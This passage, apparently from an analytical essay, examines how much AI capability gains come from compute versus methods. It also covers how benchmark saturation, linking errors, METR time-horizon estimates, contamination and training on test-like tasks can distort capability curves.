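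$$\ln\frac{y}{1-y} = \beta_0 + \beta_c \log_{10} F + \delta_{\text{period}} + \nu_{\text{developer}} + \varepsilon$$

The left-hand side is the log-odds of the score $y$, corrected for guessing. The term $\delta$ captures progress that all developers share in a given period, $\nu$ captures a lasting advantage of one developer (the "secret sauce" of the title), and $\varepsilon$ is the remainder specific to each model. Because the regression compares models from the same period and allows for differences between developers, its slope is less confounded than that of a line fitted to all the points.

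A tenfold increase in compute raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79, which multiplies the odds by 2.2. Between the first period and the last, shared progress raised the odds as much as a 7.5-fold increase in compute would have. Measured between the midpoints of those periods, this is equivalent to increasing compute about 3.5-fold a year, but the yearly rate is misleading because it implies steady progress. The coefficients for the second and third periods are nearly identical (0.70 and 0.69), so the regression shows one early jump and no further shared progress.

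Mertens and colleagues conclude that compute explains 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier. They examine the frontier gain from Llama 2 70B, which scored 30.2 percent, to GPT-4.5, which scored 84.6 percent, a rise of 2.5 in log-odds. Compute contributes 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the developers' own methods 0.3, while the model-specific term subtracts 1.3.

That negative term is suspicious. It means that GPT-4.5 did much worse than its compute would predict, and an overestimate of that compute would produce the same result. The website LifeArchitect.ai, an outside source, estimated the compute at 10^27.6, or about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That would be a bigger increase over GPT-4 than the hundredfold increase of a full GPT generation, whereas OpenAI itself described a tenfold increase. If the true figure were ten times lower than the estimate and the regression's slope stayed the same,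 compute would account for 2.1 of the 2.5.

The choice of slope matters even more. When Mertens and colleagues split the major developers' models into a smaller and a larger half by compute, a tenfold increase in compute corresponded to a gain of 1.10 in the smaller half and 0.47 in the larger. With the slope for larger models, compute accounts for 1.7 of the 2.5 gain. Using the lower compute figure as well reduces that to about 1.3, or roughly half the gain, which is close to the result from the split by Llama families. The difference between the two slopes has several possible causes, including larger errors in the compute estimates for big proprietary models.

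Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the LifeArchitect.ai estimates and report that compute remained the main source of frontier progress. Its share was also about three-quarters on MATH Level 5. But they left out ten reasoning models, including o1, because their data didn't cover the compute such models use while answering. With those models included, frontier progress depended less on scale. The study is therefore good evidence about the years when developers mainly scaled up pretraining, but weaker evidence about what followed.

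### Small models that beat large ones

Away from the frontier, the same data show that methods account for most of the gains. Among major developers, the smallest later model to reach 15 percent on MMLU-Pro used 50 times less compute than the first model to do so. With small developers included, the reduction was about 8,000-fold. Even within one company, after adjusting for release date, models at the 90th percentile of compute efficiency were 41 times more efficient than those at the 10th.

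Sara Hooker uses examples of this kind to make a broader argument. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) asks whether bigger is always better, and *On the Slow Death of Scaling* argues that the relationship between training compute and performance is highly uncertain and changing fast. For instance, Llama 3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5 percent of the parameters. According to Dubach's *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, Hooker found a systematic trend in two years of submissions to the Open LLM Leaderboard, which is also the main source for Mertens and colleagues.

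The examples are real, but parameter counts overstate the reduction in compute. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon 180B was trained on 3.5 trillion. The $6ND$ formula gives 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP for Llama and 3.8 × 10²⁴ for Falcon, so Falcon used only about five times as much training compute despite having more than 22 times as many parameters. The most striking reductions may also leave out compute used elsewhere. The 50-fold reduction ends with Minitron 4B, which Nvidia made by shrinking a larger model. Its listed 10^21.4 FLOP would cover only about 100 billion training tokens, so the figure appears to omit the training of the larger model.

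A new small model beating an old large one shows that $b$ has risen. It doesn't show that $k$ has fallen, because the two models differ in both method and compute. Finding out whether scaling up still helps would require training a larger model with the new method. Hooker's examples are therefore compatible with high returns to scale, although they undermine any attempt to judge a model's capability from its compute alone.

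### Anthropic's account

In December 2026 Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. McCandlish made the same point when disclosing Anthropic's compute figures. According to IT之家, he said that frontier progress tracks compute less closely than outsiders expect, and that it could speed up as AI takes over more algorithms research, even if training runs don't grow much. 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026) summarises the claim as more capability from the same or less compute.

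Anthropic can judge this better than any outsider because it has exact compute figures and can train a small model with last year's recipe for comparison. But neither statement includes a numerical split, and both concern one developer. McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, so the split may differ at other developers.

Part of the disagreement with Mertens and colleagues comes from the periods covered. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best ECI score began to rise 90 percent faster in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Ho and colleagues found a similar break in their own data, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. If compute kept growing 4.5-fold a year throughout and $k$ stayed at 0.168, compute would have contributed 0.25 units a year in both periods, while methods'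 contribution would have risen from 0.10 to 0.44. Compute's share of the rise would have dropped from 72 percent to 37 percent. Mertens and colleagues mostly studied the kind of models built before the shift to reasoning models, and Kaplan was writing two years after it, so both could be right about their own period.

In the equation, the "algorithmic" part, $b$, is whatever training compute doesn't explain. It includes gains from better data and from longer reasoning, although the gains from longer reasoning come from compute that the horizontal axis leaves out.

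### Methods that work better at larger scale

The split so far rests on the assumption that a better method helps equally at every scale, raising the whole line on the chart without changing its slope. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small language models with old and new methods.

One study started from an estimate that better algorithms had made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. It replaced improvements in a small modern Transformer with older versions, such as earlier activation functions, normalisation and optimisers. Most of the improvements raised efficiency by less than a factor of two. Combined with the switch from the LSTM, an older network design that reads text one token at a time, they made training 7.9 times more efficient, compared with the 21.7 times predicted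 by multiplying the separate gains. Nearly all of the estimated 22,000-fold gain was therefore absent at small scale.

Gundlach and colleagues found much of it in the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, whose advantage grew with scale. To match the Transformer at a modest level of loss, an LSTM needed 7.9 times more compute. At a better level it needed 29 times more. The reason is a difference in exponents. Suppose the reducible part of the loss (the part above the floor) falls as $F^{-a}$, with a larger exponent for the new method. The saving from switching, for a run that would have used compute $F$ with the old method, is then:

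$$\text{saving}(F) = \text{constant} \times F^{\,1 - a_{\text{old}}/a_{\text{new}}}$$

If the exponents are equal, the power of $F$ is zero and the saving is the same at every scale. If they are 0.08 and 0.10, the power is 0.2, and the saving grows by a factor of 1.6 with each tenfold increase in compute. Over a millionfold increase in compute, the saving grows 16-fold, even if nobody invents anything new.

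The measured curves, extrapolated to 2023 compute levels, imply a 352-fold efficiency gain from Transformers. Replacing the scaling rule of Kaplan and colleagues with that of Hoffmann and colleagues adds a factor of 3.7, which also grows with scale. The remaining improvements bring the total gain to about 3,360-fold. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88 percent of this total on a logarithmic scale. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that growing compute, rather than a steady supply of new ideas, may explain most of the algorithmic progress that earlier studies measured.

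Their largest Transformer had only 29 million parameters, and they extrapolated curves that begin at 10¹⁶ FLOP to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. The 352-fold figure depends heavily on the LSTM's exponent, which better tuning might improve, though the two changes still made up most of the gain when they varied the gap between the exponents by 25 percent in either direction. A further limit for capability charts is that the clearest case of scale dependence, the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, falls outside the period that the ECI covers. Developers had made that switch years before 2023, when the index's model list begins, and modern and early Transformers turned out to have nearly the same exponent.

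There are hints of it within that period. Mertens and colleagues' formula for shared progress, applied to their two halves of the major developers' models, gives a factor of about 51 for the larger models and 1.7 for the smaller ones. But each half has only 61 models, and compute errors that flatten the slope for large models would inflate the factor of 51. Mertens and colleagues also tested for a change directly by letting the slope on compute differ between periods. The slope was about 25 percent higher in the last period than in the first, but the uncertainty was too large to rule out no change.

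Data could be another scale-dependent improvement. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most progress in software may come from better data, with much of the rest from scaling up a handful of scale-dependent changes. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* compares the recipes and datasets of 2019 and 2025. OpenWebText, the 2019 dataset, had about 9 billion tokens, which at 20 tokens per parameter is enough for a run of about 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP at the same ratio needs nearly 6 trillion tokens, more than 600 times as many. A developer training at 10²⁵ FLOP therefore needs a much larger clean dataset, while one training at 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP would gain little from it beyond its better quality.

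### Why there is no clean split

When a method changes the slope, there is no single answer to how much progress is due to compute. Suppose two methods give the same score at 10²² FLOP, but each tenfold increase in compute adds 8 index points with the old method and 12 with the new one.

| | 10²³ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Old method | 108 | 132 |
| New method | 112 | 148 |

A developer who moves from the old method at 10²³ FLOP to the new one at 10²⁶ gains 40 points. If we count the compute first, it adds 24 points (60 percent of the gain) and the method adds 16. If we count the method first, it adds 4 points and the compute adds 36 (90 percent). The two orders differ by the 12 points that the developer gains only by making both changes, and we can't tell from the four scores which order is better.

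*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme case. Economists often measure technical progress as the growth that inputs fail to explain, and AI researchers have borrowed the idea by writing capability as $C = A \cdot T$, with $A$ for algorithms and $T$ for training compute. Suppose the true relationship is instead:

$$C = \min(A, T) \cdot T$$

If $A$ and $T$ are both 10, capability is 100. Doubling $A$ alone changes nothing, because there is too little compute to exploit the better algorithms. Doubling both raises capability to 400. An analyst who uses the simple formula will divide 400 by the new $T$ of 20, find that $A$ has doubled, and credit algorithms with half the growth on a logarithmic scale, even though the better algorithms would have contributed nothing without the extra compute.

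The choice of baseline creates a similar ambiguity. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger Transformers with a mixture-of-experts design. The efficiency advantage of the same models grows by 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs but stays at a factor of two relative to ordinary Transformers.

This matters less when the comparison covers a smaller range of compute. In the example above, the disputed points equal the difference between the two slopes multiplied by the number of tenfold increases in compute, so they shrink as the range narrows. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Matching the new model with the 2025 algorithms would have taken 10²⁶ FLOP, so the efficiency gain appears to be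 about 3.3-fold. At the 2025 compute level, the new algorithms reduce the compute needed by a factor of 2.5. The correction is modest because compute has only tripled. Davidson guesses that AI companies measure their progress over similarly short intervals, in which case their internal figures would be only slightly inflated. The correction can be larger for a trend fitted across several powers of ten in compute.

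*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* raises the possibility that researchers developed methods suited to large scale because they expected compute to keep growing. Had compute stood still, they might have looked for methods that help small models, and found some. In that case, even perfect experiments running today's methods at past levels of compute would underestimate what research could have achieved without the extra compute.

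## What does benchmark saturation do to the curve?

Dividing the rise between compute and methods assumes that the plotted scores are accurate, but the benchmarks behind them stop being useful as models improve. A benchmark is saturated when scores are so near the top that it no longer separates models. Saturation can make steady progress look like a slowdown or hide a real change of pace.

### The life of MMLU

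*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that GPT-3, the best language model when the exam benchmark MMLU came out in 2020, scored 43.9 percent. The older GPT-2 scored 32.4 percent, not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing. GPT-4 reached 86.4 percent by 2023, GPT-4o got 88.7 percent in 2024, and GPT-4.1 got 90.2 percent in 2025. After that, developers mostly stopped reporting MMLU scores. All frontier models since 2024 have scored between 88 and 93 percent, a range so narrow that the differences could be noise.

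Models kept improving after 2023, but a chart of MMLU alone would show progress almost stopping that year, because the benchmark had no questions left that could measure the improvement. METR's time horizon, the length of task a model completes with a 50% success rate, grew from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 40 minutes for o1 at the end of 2024.

Humanity's Last Exam, a harder successor, is also moving toward saturation, with its best score rising from 13.4 percent at its release in early 2025 to 44.7 percent by April 2026. Other tests reached their limits in 2026, including METR's software tasks and most of the benchmarks in Anthropic's internal index.

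### Wrong answer keys

MMLU scores level off below 100 percent because about 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors. Lee puts the highest score a model could get without cheating at about 93 percent. If the answer key is wrong for a share $e$ of the questions, and models that know the right answer lose those marks, the expected score is:

$$\text{score} = (1 - e)\,q$$

Here $q$ is the share of the sound questions that the model answers correctly. GPT-4.1's score of 90.2 percent then corresponds to answering 96.5 percent of the sound questions correctly. The ceiling is slightly imprecise in practice, because some faulty questions are only ambiguous and a model may happen to choose the listed answer.

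Even an index based on a sigmoid can flatten if the analyst ignores a benchmark ceiling below 100 percent. Suppose two models answer 95 and 99 percent of the sound MMLU questions correctly. Their log-odds of success on those questions differ by 1.65. Their raw scores are 88.8 and 92.6 percent, and an index that treated 100 percent as achievable would put them only 0.45 apart, almost three-quarters less. Gaps between weak models would hardly change.

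Epoch AI avoids this by rescaling scores to the best achievable result, but near the top the correction is sensitive to the error count. A raw score of 91 percent becomes 97.3 percent if the ceiling is 93.5 percent, and 98.9 percent if the ceiling is 92 percent. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1 per ECI point, that difference corresponds to about nine ECI points. The full index would move much less, because the model's other scores also count.

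Finding the errors takes a lot of checking. In *The Epoch Brief* of October 8, 2026, Elliot Stewart announced Benchmark Reviews, an Epoch AI initiative that audits benchmarks and labels them verified, flawed or lacking enough information. Readers can learn from a label that a benchmark is flawed, but to correct the curve they need an error rate, like the one Epoch AI found for the first version of FrontierMath's Tiers 1–3. A reader who didn't know about those errors and saw raw scores level off well below 100 percent might have concluded that models could not get any better at mathematics.

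### Why a small error matters more near the top

Under the ECI formula, $p = \sigma(\alpha(C - D))$, the expected score $p$ rises with capability $C$ at a rate of:

$$\frac{dp}{dC} = \alpha\,p(1-p)$$

A small scoring error $\Delta p$ therefore shifts the estimated capability by about:

$$\Delta C \approx \frac{\Delta p}{\alpha\,p(1-p)}$$

The product $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 at a score of 50 percent and 0.0475 at 95 percent, so the same error moves the estimate 5.3 times as far at 95 percent as at 50 percent. The table shows how far an error of one percentage point moves the estimate for the slopes of ARC-AGI (0.21) and WeirdML (0.08).

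| Score | Shift on ARC-AGI | Shift on WeirdML |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2 ECI points | 0.5 ECI points |
| 80% | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 95% | 1.0 | 2.6 |
| 98% | 2.4 | 6.4 |

The factor of five applies to errors of a fixed size, such as those from a bad prompt or a few wrong answers in the key. The factor for luck is smaller, because luck moves high scores by fewer points. On a test with 200 questions, it typically shifts a score of 50 percent by 3.5 points and a score of 95 percent by 1.5. The resulting uncertainty about capability is still 2.3 times as large at 95 percent as at 50 percent, and a test would need more than five times as many questions to remove that difference.

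### Averages flatten and indices blur

Saturation affects a plain average of scores differently from a stitched index like the ECI, which links easy and hard benchmarks. Suppose each new model is 10 points more capable than the last. Every model is tested on the same three benchmarks, which have difficulties of 130, 140 and 150 and slopes of 0.1. The last column of the table gives the typical error in a stitched estimate if each score is off by about three percentage points and the analyst knows the difficulties exactly.

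| True capability | Average score | Gain in average | Typical error in stitched index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 50% | 20 points | 0.8 |
| 150 | 70% | 20 | 0.9 |
| 160 | 85% | 15 | 1.3 |
| 170 | 94% | 8 | 2.6 |
| 180 | 98% | 4 | 6.1 |

The average shows a clear bend that doesn't exist in the models. The stitched index has no such bend, but by the last row its typical error is more than half the gain from one model to the next, so readers could easily miss a real slowdown there.

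Adding a benchmark with a difficulty of 170 would reduce the error for the last model from 6.1 points to 1.5. But that one benchmark would provide 94 percent of the information about the model's capability. If the benchmark mostly tests mathematics, the top of a "general" index would mostly measure mathematical ability.

### Is the ECI saturation-proof?

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* presents the index as a way to compare models over periods long enough for single benchmarks to saturate, and points out that it has no maximum. Both statements are true, but saturation can still affect the index. It can measure a model well only if it includes benchmarks that are neither trivial nor impossible for that model, and the hardest of these are usually the newest.

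Ho and colleagues thought they had probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models had done well on them. If every model tested so far scored about 2 percent on a new benchmark, its estimated difficulty would depend on its slope. In the original units, where GPT-4 and GPT-5 are about one unit apart, the benchmark would be 1.9 units above those models with a slope of 2, and 3.9 units above them with a slope of 1. Similar low scores from similar models aren't enough to determine which slope is right, and the two difficulty estimates differ by more than 45 ECI points.

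This matters for the first model that scores 50 percent on the new benchmark and nearly 100 percent on everything else. The formula sets its capability equal to the benchmark's difficulty, and its older scores are too close to the ceiling to lower the estimate much. If the difficulty were overestimated, the model's capability would be too, and the curve would bend upwards, whereas saturation flattens an average of scores. Later models with intermediate scores would help to determine the slope, and the first model's estimate could then fall when Epoch AI refits the index.

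When the scores carry so little information, the estimates depend more on the rest of the statistical model. The penalty in the original fit most affects a model whose scores are all near the ceiling. The Bayesian version would mostly give such a model a wide interval, whose position would depend heavily on the prior.

Epoch AI gives a model a general ECI only if it has several mid-range scores. The indices for mathematics and software require at least two scores between 5 and 95 percent in the field. A model that saturated almost every benchmark would therefore get no score, and it would be missing from the chart where a reader might expect a plateau.

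The ECI showed no sign of a plateau by October 2026, and Stewart described its upward trend as continuing "unabated". This is good evidence that saturation has not falsely flattened the curve, but it doesn't rule out that the newest models are placed too high.

### How errors build up between easy and hard tests

A long curve depends on a chain of comparisons from easy benchmarks to harder ones. Analysts call a mistake in one of these comparisons a linking error. If a curve depends on $k$ links in a row, each with an independent random error of typical size $s$, the typical error across the whole chain is:

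$$s\sqrt{k}$$

If every link has the same bias $b$, the total bias over $k$ links is $k\,b$. With four links, random errors of 2 ECI points each add up to about 4 points, while a constant overestimate of 2 points per link adds up to 8. The real index has many parallel links, which reduces the random errors, but a shared bias would remain.

Unlike ordinary noise, a linking error moves every model above the link by the same amount, so the dots can form a tidy line even when the distance between old and new models is wrong. Ho and colleagues found the ten best models within about 0.2 units of each other, or roughly 5 ECI points. An error in the link between those models and older ones would move all ten up or down together without changing their ranking.

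A bias of the same size at every link stretches the scale evenly, so a straight line stays straight but has the wrong slope. A bias that is larger for the newest links, where the fewest models have informative scores, bends the line. At the recent pace of 14 ECI points a year, the best score rises 28 points in two years, and a 4-point error over those two years would change the apparent slope by about 14 percent. An error of that size could hide a modest slowdown, but not a halving of the pace.

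### METR runs short of hard tasks

METR's time horizons also have no maximum. The suite METR used in early 2026 had about 230 tasks, which would take a person anywhere from one second to more than 20 hours, with none over 30 hours. METR models each AI's success rate with an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of task length, and the time horizon is the length at which that curve crosses 50 percent. To locate the crossing precisely, METR needs tasks that the AI usually fails.

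Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, solved some of the longest tasks in METR's suite. METR estimated its time horizon at 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's Ajeya Cotra says the interval is so wide because the suite is nearly saturated and has few very long tasks (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra 2026). At five ECI points per doubling of the time horizon, the interval covers about 18 ECI points, more than a year of progress. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the estimate to something like 8 or 20 hours.

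The lengths of the longest tasks are uncertain. In the January release of this suite, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of 31 long tasks and estimated the rest. In a March analysis of its own modelling choices, METR (2026) found that 80 percent of such estimates are within a factor of four of a task's true length. METR has also probably overestimated the lengths of the tasks that appear longest, which would make the best models' time horizons too long. METR's rough correction lowers those horizons by about 30 percent, but the right figure could be anywhere from 0 to 60 percent.

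The same analysis reports that METR had mistakenly included a regularisation penalty that made the fitted curves too shallow. The penalty tended to lower the time horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones, so progress looked faster than the data implied. Removing it cut recent models' time horizons by up to 20 percent.

When a model's time horizon is close to the length of the longest tasks in the suite, better scores on short tasks can lower its estimate. When METR replaced Opus 4.6's results on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with perfect scores, its time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Occasional failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, so it reached 50 percent at a longer task length. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut the estimate to just over 7 hours, almost entirely because of a few machine-learning research tasks on which the model did unusually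 well. These estimates all fall inside the published interval, so the interval is a better summary than the 12-hour figure.

By June the suite could no longer set an upper limit on a new model's capabilities, as METR (2026) found when it tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's release. METR judged the results consistent with a "roughly on-trend" advance, partly because of additional evidence from Anthropic. Placing Mythos 5 on the trend line because of that judgment would not provide new evidence that the line is straight.

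Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive. METR pays its human testers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would agree to do it.

### METR's November 2026 update

METR extended its measurements in November. The update, by Kinniment and colleagues, found that capabilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The update puts the doubling time of time horizons at 3.6 months, or about tenfold growth a year. METR's original work found a doubling time of seven months, or a little over threefold growth a year.

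Earlier figures suggest that saturation did not cause all of this speed-up. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to o1 in December 2024, the time horizon rose from 4 to 40 minutes, doubling every 6.3 months. From o1 to Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it rose to 12 hours, doubling every 3.4 months. Even at 5.3 hours, the bottom of the interval for Opus 4.6, the doubling time would be 4.7 months.

Those numbers may understate how fast progress was in the later period. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Among tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for the models. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes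 to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Most of the rise from GPT-4 to o1 came in this easier range, while later models kept advancing quickly beyond it.

An outside check suggests that the growth rate is more reliable than the time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times, including failed attempts and tasks that no tester had completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. Counting failed human attempts raised the time horizons by 28 to 47 percent, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people could raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

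The growth rate is more reliable because an error that multiplies every time horizon by the same amount shifts the whole line without changing its slope, though an error that grows with task length would change it. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given its harder tasks to stronger people. If METR had, those tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical expert, and time horizons would be growing faster than the chart shows.

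Tasks that require judgement are harder to fit into such a curve. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its researchers score the results. According to Newsroom America, METR staff considered none of the designs useful, although METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In the same week, OpenAI similarly reported that its models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on the tasks in METR's original suite, which are easier to do and to check.

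Coding and mathematics problems have answers that a computer can check, which makes them convenient for benchmarks and reinforcement learning. A capability curve made mostly from such tests could stay straight while judgement improved much more slowly, or it could fail to show a sudden improvement in judgement. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

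## How do contamination and selection bias the curve?

A benchmark with plenty of unsolved questions can still produce misleading scores. If a model's training data included the questions, a high score may partly reflect memorization. If a developer tested many versions of a model and published the best result, the score partly reflects luck. Either bias changes the curve's slope only if it grows or shrinks along the horizontal axis.

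### Copied questions

One way to measure how much contamination raises scores is to write a new test of the same difficulty and compare results. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) did this for GSM8k, a widely used set of arithmetic word problems from 2021. Human annotators wrote 1,205 new problems (GSM1k) without help from any language model. People asked to pick the one new problem out of five were right 22 percent of the time, against 20 percent for guessing. The two sets were also about equally hard for people, who solved an average of 4.1 GSM8k problems or 4.4 GSM1k problems in 15 minutes.

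Some models were up to 8 percent less accurate on the new problems than on GSM8k. The gap appeared at almost every size in the Phi and Mistral families. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8k tended to have larger gaps, so memorization probably explains part of the difference. But the leading models of the time did about equally well on both sets, and even Phi-2, whose accuracy fell by 6 percent, solved more than half of the new problems.

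Mistral Large was the only Mistral model with no gap. Zhang and colleagues doubted that Mistral had cleaned the training data for its largest model alone. They thought it more likely that strong models learn arithmetic well enough to solve new problems, whether or not they have seen the old ones.

GSM8k was already easy for the best models in 2024, and memorization can raise scores more on harder tests. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports an experiment in fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, specialized dataset. A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 42.5 percent on six benchmarks after fine-tuning on 15,000 clean examples, and 53.3 percent after fine-tuning on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of the benchmarks. Fine-tuning on 1.2 million clean examples gave 61.2 percent, so contamination produced more than half the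 gain of using eighty times as much clean data.

Contamination also contributed to OpenAI's decision to stop reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, the test of real software bugs. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) notes that the best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months. The tasks come from public code repositories, which many developers use as training data. To check for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each task for up to 15 turns. For some tasks, each model reproduced the original bug fix or exact details of the problem text.

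GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that was not in the task description. The model's reasoning included the parameter and the approximate software version that introduced it.

OpenAI concluded that rising scores on this benchmark increasingly reflect exposure to the tasks. Its evidence shows that models from three companies had seen some of the tasks, but not how many percentage points this added to their scores. OpenAI also found that flawed tests rejected correct solutions, which would lower scores, so the two problems partly offset each other.

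### Near-copies

Developers usually look for contamination by searching training data for long strings of text that also appear in a benchmark. This misses questions that pose the same problem in different words. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) looked for such questions in Olmo 3's public training data, searching 1 percent of the pretraining data and all of the post-training data.

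They found near-copies of every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and of 76 percent of the competition problems in their CodeForces test set. They tried several standard filters, including reconstructions of those used for GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5. No single filter removed more than 6.5 percent of the near-copies.

Some of this overlap is hard to avoid. One MBPP exercise asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and any large collection of Python code will contain such functions. A model learns something useful from them, but practice on near-copies might raise its benchmark score much more than its broader skill.

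Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on artificial near-copies of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both that half and the other half, for which the fine-tuning data included no near-copies. Accuracy on a related test, TrueDetective, stayed flat. But Olmo 3 scored little better than chance on TrueDetective before fine-tuning, so that test might have missed a real improvement.

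In a more realistic experiment, near-copies made up 4 in every 10,000 training items, the rate Spiesberger and colleagues had estimated for natural data. Three models still gained 10 to 11 points on MuSR questions they had not practised. The search had found no natural near-copies of MuSR itself, so the experiment measures how much contamination at this rate could raise a benchmark score, not how much it has raised published MuSR scores.

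Some developers now check their training data for near-copies of test items as well as exact ones. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, using exact matching, near-duplicate searches and judgements of similarity in meaning. Such a check is much harder for a pretraining dataset with trillions of tokens.

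### Training on the kind of task tested

A developer can also raise a score without using any test questions, by training the model on the same kind of task. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, measured the effect in 56 base models, which are models that have not yet had the fine-tuning that turns them into assistants. They fitted this formula to the scores:

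$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r$$

$A$ is accuracy, $C$ is pretraining compute, $r$ is the score from guessing, and $c_e$ is the point at which models begin to do better than guessing. $N$ is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the advantage of newer models at the same compute. This advantage was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8k.

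Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned all the models on the same practice material for each benchmark and tested them again. The material was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU, and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8k. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and the difference between the two groups became small and statistically insignificant.

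In another experiment, fine-tuning only the older models produced a gap much like the original one. The researchers also changed the format of two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, which are normally scored by which answer the model assigns the highest probability, without listing the options. Newer models had no significant advantage in that format, but they outperformed older models when the researchers listed the options as in MMLU. When the researchers removed the list from MMLU, the newer models' advantage there disappeared. The newer models were apparently better at multiple-choice tests but had no more knowledge for the same compute.

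This changes how much of the improvement can be attributed to compute and how much to methods. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured how much the best accuracy at each level of compute had improved since November 2023. When all models received the same extra training, the improvement was only a sixth as large. Much of what looked like algorithmic progress on these two benchmarks was therefore an advantage that older models could gain from a little extra training.

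Equal practice also made the relationship between scores and the logarithm of compute more linear. Among the older models, the R² of the fit on MMLU rose from 0.63 to 0.95. This is good evidence that compute mattered a great deal for base models with up to 70 billion parameters. The study predates reasoning models, so it can't show how much of their gains came from practice on similar tasks.

Whether practice on test-like questions counts as a bias depends on what the index is supposed to measure. Skill at choosing between lettered options has little use outside tests, but a model that has practised on 600,000 mathematics problems may really be better at mathematics. The index overstates general capability only to the extent that the practice does not help with other tasks.

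### How contamination can hide a flattening

Suppose the gains from compute shrink, with three successive tenfold increases adding 10, 8 and 6 index points. The table shows the effect of inflating every model's score by 5 points and, separately, of inflating the last two scores by 2 and 6 points respectively.

| Training compute | True capability | With equal inflation | With growing inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
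| 10²³ FLOP | 120 | 125 | 120 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 130 | 135 | 130 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 138 | 143 | 140 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 144 | 149 | 150 |

Equal inflation leaves the flattening visible. Growing inflation turns it into a perfectly straight line with a gain of 10 points per step.

In a stitched index such as the ECI, copied questions on one benchmark may not shift the trend line if they help every model by the same amount in index units, because the fit will estimate a lower difficulty for that benchmark and leave the capability estimates unchanged. Unequal inflation can affect the estimates even for uncontaminated models, through the links between tests. For example, suppose a model links an old test with a slope of 2 to a new test, and leaked questions raise its score on the old test from 50 to 60 percent. A later model placed only by the new test then moves up by about 5 ECI points.

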